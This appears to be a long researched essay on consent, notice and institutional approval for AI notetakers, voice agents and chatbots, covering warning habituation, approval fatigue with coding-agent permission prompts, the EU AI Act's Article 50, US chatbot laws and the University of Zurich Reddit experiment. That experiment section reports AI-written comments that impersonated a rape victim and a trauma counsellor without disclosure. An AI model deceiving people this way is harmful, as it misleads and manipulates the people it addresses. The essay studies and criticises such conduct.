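Someone who objects to an AI is protected only if she notices the request for consent, understands it, dares to refuse and has her refusal obeyed. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, given that the previous ones did, about 41% of objectors are protected (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The 80% is invented, but the real rates would multiply in the same way.

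Improving one step isn't enough. If every objector noticed the request, the total would rise only to 51%. To protect 90% of objectors, each step would have to work more than 97% of the time. If the chance of understanding were 42%, the quiz pass rate for parents who saw slides, the total would fall to 21%. That is probably too low, because the quiz covered arbitration clauses, and an objector doesn't need to know about those to know that she doesn't want a machine listening. People who dislike AI notetakers on principle could skip the understanding step, which would also raise their total to 51%.

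Someone who objects to being transcribed usually has to succeed more than once. If she attends five meetings in a week and her chances in each are independent, she has about a 1% chance of staying out of every transcript. The chances aren't fully independent, because speaking up on Monday may make it easier on Tuesday, so the true figure would lie between 1% and 41%, her chance in a single meeting. If she doesn't want any of her words in a training dataset, failing in one meeting may be enough to defeat that aim.

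### What repetition does to attention

The calculation also assumes that people notice the fiftieth request as readily as the first. Psychologists call a weakening response to repetition *habituation*, and there is good evidence that it happens with on-screen warnings.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed 102 students for three weeks as they installed and ranked three phone apps each weekday. The apps came from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The instructions told students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, including recording from the microphone at any time. Students had to pass a quiz on this rule before they started, and were warned that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

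The students saw about five of these screens a day. At the start they rejected 87% of the risky apps, and by the end only 64%. They knew the rule, and afterwards they rated the risky permissions 6 out of 7 for concern, so they hadn't stopped caring. Students whose screens kept changing colours, symbols or animation were still rejecting 76% of the risky apps at the end, compared with 55% for those who always saw the same design. Both groups had the same experience of the consequences, so learning that nothing bad happened when they broke the rule may explain some of the decline, but it can't explain all of it.

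Responses partly recovered after a day or more without warnings. In a separate experiment, Vance and colleagues measured eye movements and brain activity over a working week and found the same decline in attention and partial recovery overnight.

Habituation also makes it harder to notice when a request changes. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues had people respond to the same pop-up many times before changing part of its text. According to Vance and colleagues' review of this research, showing the pop-up more often cut the share who noticed the change immediately to about a third. A colleague who has approved the same notetaker every Monday since spring is in much the same position if its terms change to allow AI training.

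People may also bring the habit from elsewhere. In *Trained to accept?*, researchers showed a consent dialog in 12 variations to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that stressed that the choice was voluntary reduced agreement, perhaps because they made the dialog look less like the ones people click through by reflex. The researchers inferred the role of past licences rather than observing it. If they are right, an AI company could get more people to agree by making its request look like a standard legal notice, but it should avoid this if it wants a thoughtful answer.

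#### The experiment that found no fatigue

Farronato and colleagues compared people who saw more cookie banners with people who saw fewer, and their results ruled out an effect on choices larger than about 7 percentage points. This is evidence against the idea that every extra request changes people's answers.

The browser experiment is weaker evidence about attention. A cookie banner had no correct answer, so someone who accepted by reflex on Monday and again on Sunday would show no change. The students had to tell risky screens from safe ones, so a habitual answer showed up as a mistake. Participants in the browser experiment had also seen cookie banners for years, so both groups may have been tired of them before it began.

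People don't always give the same answer to frequent requests. *Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* followed 157 people for six weeks as their phone apps asked for access to particular features. They accepted 84% of the requests, but refused 23% of microphone requests and only 10% of calendar requests. People seem able to distinguish between requests when each one names something specific and comes when they can see why an app might want it. That is encouraging for a notetaker that asks at the start of a meeting, but less so for a general clause about "AI features".

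Nobody has run the equivalent test on conversations. The hosts of a company's weekly meeting could ask for consent in the usual words, then one week add that the vendor will train on the transcript, and count how many people react.

### People who supervise AI agents get tired too

The closest recent evidence about AI comes from software developers who use AI agents to write code. Many of these agents ask for permission before they run a command, and the developers answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day. The developers chose the AI and could lose their own files, so they have more reason to read the prompts than a guest in a meeting does.

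According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. That could be sensible, since most commands are harmless. To test whether people notice the harmful ones, the company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

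Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer, which caught 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a practice environment where a disaster would have had no consequences for them, so developers at work are probably more careful. Testers who clicked quickly may also have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, which would explain some of the decline. But a fall of more than two thirds fits the pattern in the warning experiments.

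In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners also said they grew less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped their review when in a hurry. The study concludes that a run of approvals may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A system that learned people's consent preferences from their past clicks could therefore mistake habit or fatigue for a preference.

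Some users turn off prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), users of commercial agents often have to choose between answering constant prompts and leaving the decisions to an AI reviewer they may have little control over.

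### Asking less often

An obvious response is to save requests for when they matter. Five requests a week, with 70 seconds of explanation each, would take about six minutes, slightly less than the cookie banners in the first calculation. People would also have time to recover between them. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they engage with less routine questions about something substantial. (Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to improve it, so some of the 39% are really edits.)

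The main drawback of broad consent is that it covers things the person would have refused if asked each time. Solove gives the example of an American law that required companies to get a customer's consent each time they disclosed which video she had watched. Netflix wanted to make it easier for customers to share their viewing on social media, and after it lobbied Congress, one consent could cover everything a customer watched for two years. Solove relies on the legal scholar William McGeveran, who argues that people think about whether they want others to know when they are asked about each video, and that after giving blanket consent they may forget the one they would have kept private.

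Blanket consent is riskier for conversations because people don't decide in advance what they will say. A team that agreed to an AI notetaker in January may discuss a colleague's illness in March, with a new member present who was never asked for consent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites research that found the same weakness in AI agents' permissions, since a rule that a user sets in advance may not fit a later situation.

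Asking only when the stakes are high avoids some of this, but someone has to decide when they are high. A host who wants the notes is a poor judge. Software that waited for a sensitive subject before asking would already have transcribed the first sensitive sentence before anyone could refuse. Hosts could sort conversations by type and always ask before, say, a therapy session or a disciplinary meeting. This rule would be easy to apply but would miss the routine check-up in which a patient mentions that her husband hits her.

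People would not be asked for consent in conversations classed as low-stakes, so the AI's default would apply to everyone in them, including those who would have said no. If the vendor keeps a transcript and trains on it by default, asking less often would save everyone time but take away objectors' only chance to refuse.

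## Does announcing the AI protect people?

A host who doesn't want to ask everyone's permission every time can tell people that the AI is there. This is much easier, because an announcement takes seconds and needs no reply. It helps people notice the AI and may help them understand it, but it gives them no way to refuse.

### What notice is good for when consent fails

Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, argues that privacy notices are worthwhile even if asking for consent doesn't work. He agrees with critics of click-through consent that people often have no real alternative, can't evaluate the terms, and can't keep up with the number of requests, but he thinks these objections only count against consent. Consenting usually means giving up rights, so it requires a deep understanding of the possible consequences, which privacy notices don't provide. People can use notices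 for many other purposes with less understanding. Susser argues that critics who reject notices along with consent assume the only reason to tell people something is to prepare them to agree to it.

Disclosure and consent were already separate ideas in 1973, when an American government committee proposed five principles for handling personal data. The first was that no system for keeping personal records should be secret, whether or not anyone had given permission.

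Most of the uses Susser finds for notice also apply to conversations. Someone who learns that her cloud storage service sends files to outside companies might start asking questions, even if she could never have judged its privacy policy. People who know that a system is collecting data can withhold some of it, use protective software or give the system misleading information. Withholding is easier in a conversation than on a website, because a speaker decides what to say next. Notice can also prompt people to use rights they already have. In Europe, a non-user can object to a company recording her, but only if she has heard about it.

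Notices can do some good even if their recipients never read them. A 1999 American law requires financial companies to send customers yearly privacy notices, which are usually written in dense legal language. Susser cites the law professor Peter Swire, who found that the law made many companies work out for the first time how data moved between their departments, and that many then changed some practices. Lawyers and advocacy groups also read what companies publish. The people suing over SoundHound's and ConverseNow's phone agents based their cases partly on the companies' own statements.

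Susser admits that some people take the existence of a privacy policy as a sign that a website protects them, and that companies could use notices to shift responsibility onto everyone else. His main safeguard is to use notice in addition to firm legal limits on what companies may do with data. Without those limits, a colleague who is told that an AI notetaker is running may know what is happening but have no protection except to say less.

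Holding back may protect an employee who would rather not criticise her manager on the record, but it can keep a doctor from learning something important. Many patients in the New York survey about ambient scribes expected to hold back on sensitive subjects, although in a real appointment they might forget about the microphone after a minute or become more guarded than they expected.

### Article 50 of the AI Act

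Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, makes disclosure a legal duty for some kinds of AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

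Article 50 divides the duties between providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it professionally. Providers must design AI that interacts directly with people so that they learn they are dealing with an AI. They must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, sound and images. Deployers must label deepfakes and some published text. They must also tell people when AI is used to infer their emotions or sort them into categories from biometric data, such as a face or voice.

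People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers, but the company that provides their app still has to build in the disclosure. This matters because the person who switches on an AI may forget to mention it or prefer not to. If a restaurant rents a voice agent, the agent's maker has to design it to say that it is an AI.

#### When and how the AI has to identify itself

Each person must be told that they are interacting with an AI by their first interaction with it, so someone who joins a group chat in its second week should be told too. The notice must be easy to understand and easy to see or hear. For phone calls, the Commission suggests a spoken statement at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant", and doesn't accept a distinctive tone on its own. It also rejects disclosure that appears only in the terms and conditions, vague words such as "assistant",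 and general statements that a website uses AI.

One prominent notice is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders where people are more likely to be misled or grow attached, for example with financial advice or AI companions. It also advises providers not to repeat notices so often that people stop paying attention to them.

Providers can leave out the notice if it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission limits this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a robot pet that closely resembles a real animal doesn't. Providers can't use the exception if the AI is open to members of the public who would find it less obvious, such as children. General awareness that AI phone agents exist doesn't make it obvious that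 a caller is talking to one.

#### Agents that contact other people

The Commission expects an agent that makes bookings or handles correspondence to disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. A provider that can't tell in advance whether its agent will deal with other people should instruct the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. An agent like Liv that phoned a restaurant in the EU would have to tell the hostess that it was an AI calling on behalf of Borges.

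A court might strike down the duty to name the person behind the agent, because Article 50 itself requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI. But the duty would be useful and would partly address Mehta's complaint about the assistant that phoned his friend.

Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the rules can complain to the authorities.

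### A silent notetaker doesn't count as interacting

The duty to identify an AI applies only if the AI interacts directly with people. The Commission defines interaction as a two-way exchange "with a genuine conversational or responsive character". It excludes systems that only collect data passively and can't take part in an exchange. Its examples of excluded AI include transcription tools and the transcription of customer calls for behavioural analysis.

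A notetaker that only listens and writes therefore doesn't interact directly with the people it records, and its maker has no duty under this part of Article 50 to tell them it is there. The same reasoning should apply to an ambient scribe, since the patient talks to the doctor and the doctor receives the draft.

If a woman phones a shop in Lyon and an AI answers, it has to identify itself at the start. But if a person answers while an AI transcribes the call and analyses her behaviour, this part of Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell her. In a video meeting, *Jarvis* would have to identify itself because it can speak, but Granola, which the other participants can't see, would not.

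The rest of Article 50 does little to close this gap. If the shop used AI to infer the woman's emotions from her voice, it would have to tell her, even if it ran the analysis after the call. (The AI Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.) An AI-written summary of a meeting needs a machine-readable mark, but a transcript doesn't. The mark helps people who later read the summary, but the people in the meeting may never see it.

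The gap fits the purpose of Article 50, which is mainly to stop people from mistaking a machine for a person or a fake for the real thing. A transcription tool doesn't impersonate anyone. The usual worry about notetakers is how people's data is processed, which the AI Act leaves to data protection law. A voice agent that announces itself meets the Article 50 requirement whether its maker deletes the call or trains on it.

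Under the GDPR, a firm that records its clients generally still has to tell them. But its staff have to remember to do so, whereas Article 50 of the AI Act makes providers build the notice into the product. Neither law requires a friend who records a dinner for private use to mention the notetaker, though some countries, such as Germany, have separate laws against secret recording.

### American laws on AI that talks

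US state legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). The three laws in the table show how much such legislation varies.

| Law | AI it covers | What people get | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law (SB 1001, 2018) | Bots used for sales or political influence | Disclosure, which only the state can enforce | In force |
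| California's customer service law (AB 1609) | Chatbots of businesses with over $500 million in annual revenue | Disclosure and a route to a human | Signed 28 September 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Washington's companion law (HB 2225) | Chatbots that sustain a human-like relationship | Disclosure and protections for minors | Signed in spring 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027 |

California's new customer service law is the most useful to someone who doesn't want to deal with an AI, because it lets her act on the information by asking for a person. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained the need for the bill by saying that chatbots are increasingly common "and everybody hates them". According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation End of Session Check In*, a law firm's summary, a covered business must let customers ask for a person during business hours. It must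 then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or schedule an appointment within one business day. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, describes this as a right to speak to a human, which slightly overstates the law because businesses only have to try.

Washington's law is about emotional attachment, and the National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) notes that it excludes systems used only for customer service. *A view from DC*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that the law could still cover a voice agent if the company designed it to build loyalty over repeated conversations. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists Washington among the states that let individuals sue. California's 2018 law does not let them.

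A Louisiana law regulates AI in campaign phone calls and is meant to protect voters from deceptive AI-generated campaign communications, according to WJBO's *New Louisiana Law Regulates AI In Election Campaign Phone Calls* (2026).

Like Article 50, these laws mainly cover AI that communicates with people. For AI that only listens, Americans depend on recording laws. New York, for example, requires makers of AI companions to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human, but it lets one participant record a conversation without telling the others.

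### People who admit using AI lose trust

Where the law doesn't require people to disclose that they used AI, they have good reasons not to. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments on whether people trust someone less after learning that they used AI. The tasks ranged from communication and data analysis to art, and the people using AI included supervisors, subordinates and professors. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants in total, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

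Disclosing AI use consistently lowered trust. Changing the wording, making disclosure mandatory, or telling participants about the AI beforehand didn't prevent this. But people were trusted even less when someone else exposed their AI use.

*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), a follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, examines why people trust someone less after learning that they used AI. The researchers analysed written interviews about AI use, then ran an experiment with short fictional scenarios and repeated it. Participants who read that someone had used AI saw the work as less typical of how people do that job. This made the person seem less committed and less authentic, so participants trusted them less. For example, a manager who says she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates may seem to be avoiding a judgement her colleagues rely on her to make.

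Other studies have mostly found the same effect, with some exceptions. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower when they were labelled as AI-generated. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites research that found similar penalties in news, but both positive and negative effects in advertising. The samples came from the US, the Netherlands and the UK, so the penalty may differ elsewhere.

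More detailed disclosures can lower trust further. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people news articles with different amounts of information about AI's contribution. Only the detailed disclosures lowered trust, though a study this small could easily have missed a small effect from the short ones. Patients in the New York study also became less willing to accept a scribe when they learned more about it. A host who wants to stay trusted therefore has a reason to keep the announcement brief.

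Prajod and colleagues also found that disclosure made readers check an article's sources more often. This is the kind of benefit Susser has in mind, because readers could be more careful about what they believed even though they couldn't veto the AI.

#### What the experiments leave open

Most of this research is about people who used AI to produce something, such as an email, an article or a picture. It applies fairly directly to someone whose agent writes messages or makes calls for them. It applies less directly to a host with an AI notetaker, because nobody expects hosts to prove their commitment by typing the minutes themselves. When a host tells guests about the notetaker, the more likely problem is that a guest objects, asks awkward questions or becomes guarded. Granola's promise of notes "without a meeting bot" suggests that the company thinks customers want to avoid some of these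 reactions.

Researchers also usually put the disclosure directly in front of participants, so the results don't show how many people would notice or remember it in ordinary life. People in a meeting have to divide their attention between the discussion and a message in the chat, and research on repeated warnings suggests that they would pay less attention to the message each week. The Commission's guidelines rule out notices that people can easily miss, but don't specify how many people must notice them. Susser endorses a proposal by the legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman to test notices on people before companies use them, which would show how many people notice each design.

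### When it pays to stay silent

If announcing the AI puts hosts at a disadvantage, a voluntary norm favours those who stay silent. Suppose telling people harms the host by an amount *d*, through lost trust, guarded conversation or notes that someone vetoes. Staying silent harms the host only if people find out, by an amount *e*. If the chance of their finding out is *q*, silence does the host less expected harm whenever *q* × *e* is less than *d*.

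Schilke and Reimann found that exposure does more damage than disclosure, so *e* is larger than *d*. That favours honesty only if exposure is likely enough. If exposure does three times as much damage as disclosure, silence does less expected damage whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three. That chance is probably far lower for a program that runs unseen on a laptop. At 5%, exposure would have to do more than 20 times as much damage as disclosure before a host who cared only about the consequences would choose to tell people.

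Many hosts care about more than their own advantage, and some will announce the AI anyway. But a salesperson who does may find her clients warier of her than of a rival who is secretly recording them. Schilke and Reimann warn that this penalty encourages people to hide their AI use and falls on those who follow the rules. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) shows that the temptation to do so is ordinary. Some respondents feared that others would think they had done no work, and one would "probably be ashamed to admit" using the tools.

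A norm of announcing AI can also mislead people if only some hosts follow it. Suppose an AI takes notes in 60% of meetings and half of those hosts announce it. Of every 100 meetings, 30 have an announced AI, 30 have an unannounced one and 40 have none. Someone who hears no announcement therefore has a 43% chance (30 out of 70) of being in a meeting with an AI. If nine in ten of those hosts announced it, the chance would fall to 13%. Someone who has come to expect announcements may take silence as reassurance and speak more freely than she would have without the norm.

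### Law, platforms and habit

A legal duty to disclose AI gives companies a stronger reason to do so. Disclosure can still reduce trust, as it did in the experiments even when it was mandatory, but competitors who comply face the same problem.

Penalties on individual hosts probably won't be enough to make them announce the AI. California allows damages of up to $5,000 per violation, which would average at most $250 per secretly recorded meeting if 5% of recordings came to light and each led to a successful claim. That might outweigh the drawbacks of an announcement in most meetings, but few people sue their colleagues, so the real figure is much lower. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) reports a similar problem in academic publishing, where participants saw disclosure of AI use as an "honour" system because there was no way to check it.

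Putting the duty on the provider, as Article 50 does, is more promising. A regulator can test whether a voice agent identifies itself by phoning it, which is far easier than finding out what thousands of hosts tell their guests. The product then makes the announcement even if its user would rather it didn't.

Platforms could also enforce notices without a law. A video service can label bots that join a call, but not a program like Granola, which doesn't join. Granola could make its watermark and chat message compulsory, since it has already built both, but it would risk losing customers who want discretion to a rival. Vendors, like hosts, have an incentive to avoid notices, so a compulsory notice is likely to last only if every vendor has to include it.

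The penalty for disclosure may fade as AI becomes routine, but in University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann write that nobody knows yet. One reason for optimism is the Replicant Effect. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, people distrust AI-written text in settings where they think only some of the content comes from AI. If every host announced an AI, no host would stand out for it. Suspicion might also give people a reason to disclose. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a study in which readers of research abstracts speculated about AI when there was no disclosure. Disclosure settled their suspicions and made the text seem more trustworthy.

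Routine could also weaken disclosure. The same paper cites a survey of 777 researchers in which one possible reason for not disclosing AI use was that it had become normal. An announcement that opens every call may also become as routine as the warning that the call will be recorded, from which Thompson learned nothing about SoundHound.

The most useful reform would be to extend the provider's duty in Article 50 to AI that only listens. A notetaker would then have to announce itself to everyone it records, and the notice should also cover whether the vendor keeps their words or trains on them. This would take vendors little work, because Granola and others already have the tools. Non-users could be careful about what they say, object during the meeting, and find out which company to complain to. An employee whose manager wants the AI there would still have to choose between speaking on the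 record and staying quiet.

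## Can an institution decide on people's behalf?

An employee who doesn't want her manager's AI notetaker in a meeting would be in a stronger position if someone more powerful than her had settled the terms beforehand. Her employer could do that, as a hospital could for its patients or a school for its pupils. Institutional approval is a decision by such a body that an AI may take part in conversations with the people the body is responsible for.

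### One careful reader

The first argument for institutional approval is that it saves time. If 10,000 patients each spent 70 seconds on an explanation of an ambient scribe, they would spend about 194 hours in total, or nearly five working weeks. One person at the hospital who spent that long studying the software and its contract would learn far more than any of the patients.

The hospital can also use what it learns to bargain. If it is about to buy hundreds of licences, it can tell the vendor to delete the audio or lose the sale, whereas a single shopper who dislikes a software licence has no influence on the seller. The law firm Mayer Brown's *AI Notetakers* advises organisations to check whether a vendor may train on recordings or give others access to them, and to negotiate restrictions where necessary. A guest in a meeting cannot negotiate these restrictions because they have no contract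 with the vendor.

Someone also has to be accountable for the result. A patient whose words end up in the wrong place can complain to the hospital that chose the AI scribe, even if she has never heard of the vendor. In Brazil, according to Mayer Brown, the organisation and its vendor may both be liable for the damage.

Letting an institution decide for people only helps if it examines the system, bargains and takes responsibility. Research ethics boards are the most developed example, because universities and hospitals have long relied on them to review studies on people before the studies begin.

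### When a research board can waive consent

Researchers normally need the consent of the people they study. American federal rules let an ethics board, called an institutional review board, waive this requirement under five conditions, which UCSF's *Waiving Informed Consent* sets out for researchers at the University of California, San Francisco:

1. The study involves no more than minimal risk.
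2. The researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
3. If they use information that identifies people, they could not practicably use it in a form that doesn't.
4. The waiver will not harm the participants' rights and welfare.
5. Where appropriate, the researchers tell participants more about the study afterwards.

Minimal risk means roughly the risk people face in daily life. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) extended this kind of waiver to minimal-risk clinical investigations that the agency regulates.

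A board that grants a waiver allows the study to go ahead without anyone's consent. It doesn't consent on people's behalf, so the five conditions have to provide the protection that consent would have.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used 34 accounts to post more than 1,500 comments there without disclosing that AI had written them.

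*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method. The software generated 16 possible replies to each post, a language model compared them, and the researchers' account posted the winner after a random delay. In one version, another model first read the person's posting history and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers told that model that the users had "provided informed consent", although they had not.

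#### What the ethics committee saw

The project went to the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024. It was one of four proposed studies and the only one involving AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

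The university told 404 Media that such opinions from its review board are recommendations with no legal force, but the researchers told the moderators of r/changemyview that the board had approved the study, and gave an approval number. They had also ignored part of the board's advice, since the forum bans undisclosed AI.

The study also changed after the review. The moderators' public statement, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), says the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values. The researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. The researchers had also mentioned a provision that allows applications for a group of studies before fully defining each one.

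#### Testing the study against the five conditions

American rules don't bind researchers in Switzerland, but the conditions are a useful test of whether any board should have waived consent here.

The university's ethics commission later described the risks as minimal, and the researchers said they had checked every comment for harm. But the AI posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), thinks the counsellor persona alone would probably have kept the study from being classed as low-risk. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 657 of the 1,532 comments they analysed (43%) claimed a personal identity or experience, which an AI can't have.

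Being lied to by strangers is an ordinary risk on Reddit, but few of those strangers compile a profile of each person they argue with. It is unclear how much harm the comments did, because the evidence is mainly the comments themselves and the public reaction to them.

The condition about practicability is harder to judge. The researchers said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, which is true of the exact study they ran. Other researchers have found ways to study similar questions with consent:

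- For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers told participants at the start that they might encounter persuasive information. Boards at Yale and Columbia had judged the study exempt, but the researchers asked for consent anyway.
- *Outer Limits* (2026) describes a tool that inserts researchers' posts into the Reddit pages that participants see and stops their votes and comments from reaching the real forum. It still deceives them, so the researchers had a board review the study and fully debriefed participants.
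- For *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers who wanted a chatbot to talk to people who had posted toxic comments first approached the moderators of 58 forums. Seven forums eventually agreed, and the study recruited 893 participants.

People who know they are in a study may behave differently, so these designs don't fully resolve the Zurich question. But the r/changemyview moderators said they would have declined if the researchers had asked. If an expected refusal made it "impracticable" to get consent, boards could waive consent where people object most.

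The study also does poorly on the remaining conditions. The version without personalisation didn't need people's posting histories, so the researchers could have run at least part of the study without profiling anyone. The waiver also affected the rights of members who had joined what the moderators call "a decidedly human space". As for telling people afterwards, the researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Hurst says participants should also have had a chance to withdraw their data.

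Hurst would have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing. But she admits that, as a member of the committee, she might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. A board can't read in advance what a language model will write to a thousand different people, the way it can read a questionnaire.

#### Who answered for it

The moderators filed a complaint with the university and asked it to prevent publication. According to their statement, the chair of the ethics commission replied that the commission could not do so, that the lead researcher had received a formal warning, and that suppressing the study would be out of proportion to its "important insights".

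Outsiders were less forgiving. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots on the forum. Loss of trust was also a theme in the roughly 1,500 comments from users. Rules written to protect individual participants can easily miss that harm.

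Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, so responsibility lay with the researchers. That is hard to reconcile with the formal warning. Zurich's data protection commissioner said her office didn't know whether the university or individuals had carried out the study. People on the forum had largely lost the supposed advantage of institutional approval, which is that somebody answers for the result.

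The university's committee now plans to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. This follows a rule Hurst describes, that researchers working in a village or a school need the agreement of its authorities.

Researchers still run experiments on Reddit users without recruiting them. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users awards worth $1, with either a short compliment or a note that they had won a lottery. Half the awards came from an account that looked like an ordinary user's, and half from one that announced "I'm a bot, beep boop". The London School of Economics gave the study ethical approval. The researchers avoided forums about politics, mental health and self-help, and screened out posts on sensitive topics.

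This study comes much closer to meeting the five conditions. But people who won the bot's lottery posted less over the next 12 hours than people who received nothing. That was one of many comparisons and could be a fluke, but the effects of even a friendly message are hard to predict.

### Hospitals that approve a scribe

Most uses of AI in everyday conversation aren't research, so no ethics board has to review them. A hospital that adopts an ambient scribe makes that decision as a buyer.

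The University of Kansas Medical Center chose an AI scribe called Abridge, bought the licences and offered them to 181 of its 1,255 clinicians between April 2023 and February 2024. *Enhancing clinical documentation with ambient artificial intelligence* (Albrecht, Shanks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hospital's policy requires patients' written consent for all technology used during a visit. Kansas and Missouri, where most of its patients are, don't require a patient's consent to an audio recording. The hospital's policy therefore gave patients a protection that the law didn't, and each patient still decided whether to be recorded.

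In England, a regional health organisation made more detailed decisions about the software. Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, interviewed 45 people and observed 16 hours of consultations, mostly to follow a trial in 2025. Written prompts determined what the scribe put in a letter or note. According to the supplier, clinicians kept wanting to adjust their prompts, and the organisation refused because it hadn't approved the changes. Doctors also typically asked each patient for explicit consent before switching the scribe on.

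This control was slow, and some family doctors stopped using the approved scribe before the trial ended, partly because it was hard to modify. Many clinicians were already using other scribes informally and copying the results into patients' records, and several had acquired theirs for private practice. Vendors often approached doctors directly and offered free access. One manager compared keeping up with new products to playing Whac-A-Mole. In April 2025, NHS England, which ran the health service in England, required any scribe that summarises consultations to be classified as a medical device, in the lowest-risk class.

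A patient whose doctor uses an unapproved scribe doesn't benefit from the institution's review, and she probably can't tell. Stricter requirements for approved products make unapproved ones more tempting. A useful approval process therefore has to be quick enough that doctors don't go around it, and the institution has to check which products they use.

### Employers and works councils

An employer that approves an AI notetaker is deciding for people who may fear it. Asking employees for consent doesn't solve this, because they can rarely refuse their employer freely. In parts of Europe, employees elect a works council to represent them. Mayer Brown notes that national rules may require an employer to involve the council, or get its approval, before processing employees' data.

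An employer can overrule a council that has only a right to be heard. If the employer needs the council's approval, the council can demand, for example, that managers never use transcripts in performance reviews, and it can refuse without exposing any individual employee. Its approval is therefore better evidence that the terms are acceptable than 50 separate approvals from its members.

Mayer Brown also recommends that employers sort meetings by sensitivity. Staff could use an approved notetaker in routine meetings, but in meetings about discipline, performance or legal advice, AI would be off by default or need special permission. This takes the decision away from the host, who wants the notes. But the firm advises employers, and much of its concern is that transcripts could be used as evidence against them. An employee accused of misconduct might want a record of the hearing. A policy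 written only to limit the company's liability probably wouldn't provide one, but a works council could argue for it.

A council's agreement covers only the employees it represents. A customer on a call with those employees had no say in that agreement, and if she brings her own AI notetaker, neither the employer nor the council controls it.

### A chat community that votes on its bot

Some communities could make these decisions without a boss or a board. Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2025) built *Botender*, a system that lets members of a Discord chat server design their shared AI bot together. A member writes a proposal in plain English that says when the bot should act and what it should do. The system generates examples of how the bot would respond, chosen to reveal problems and disagreements. Members then discuss the proposal, edit it and vote, and the bot changes only if enough of them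 approve.

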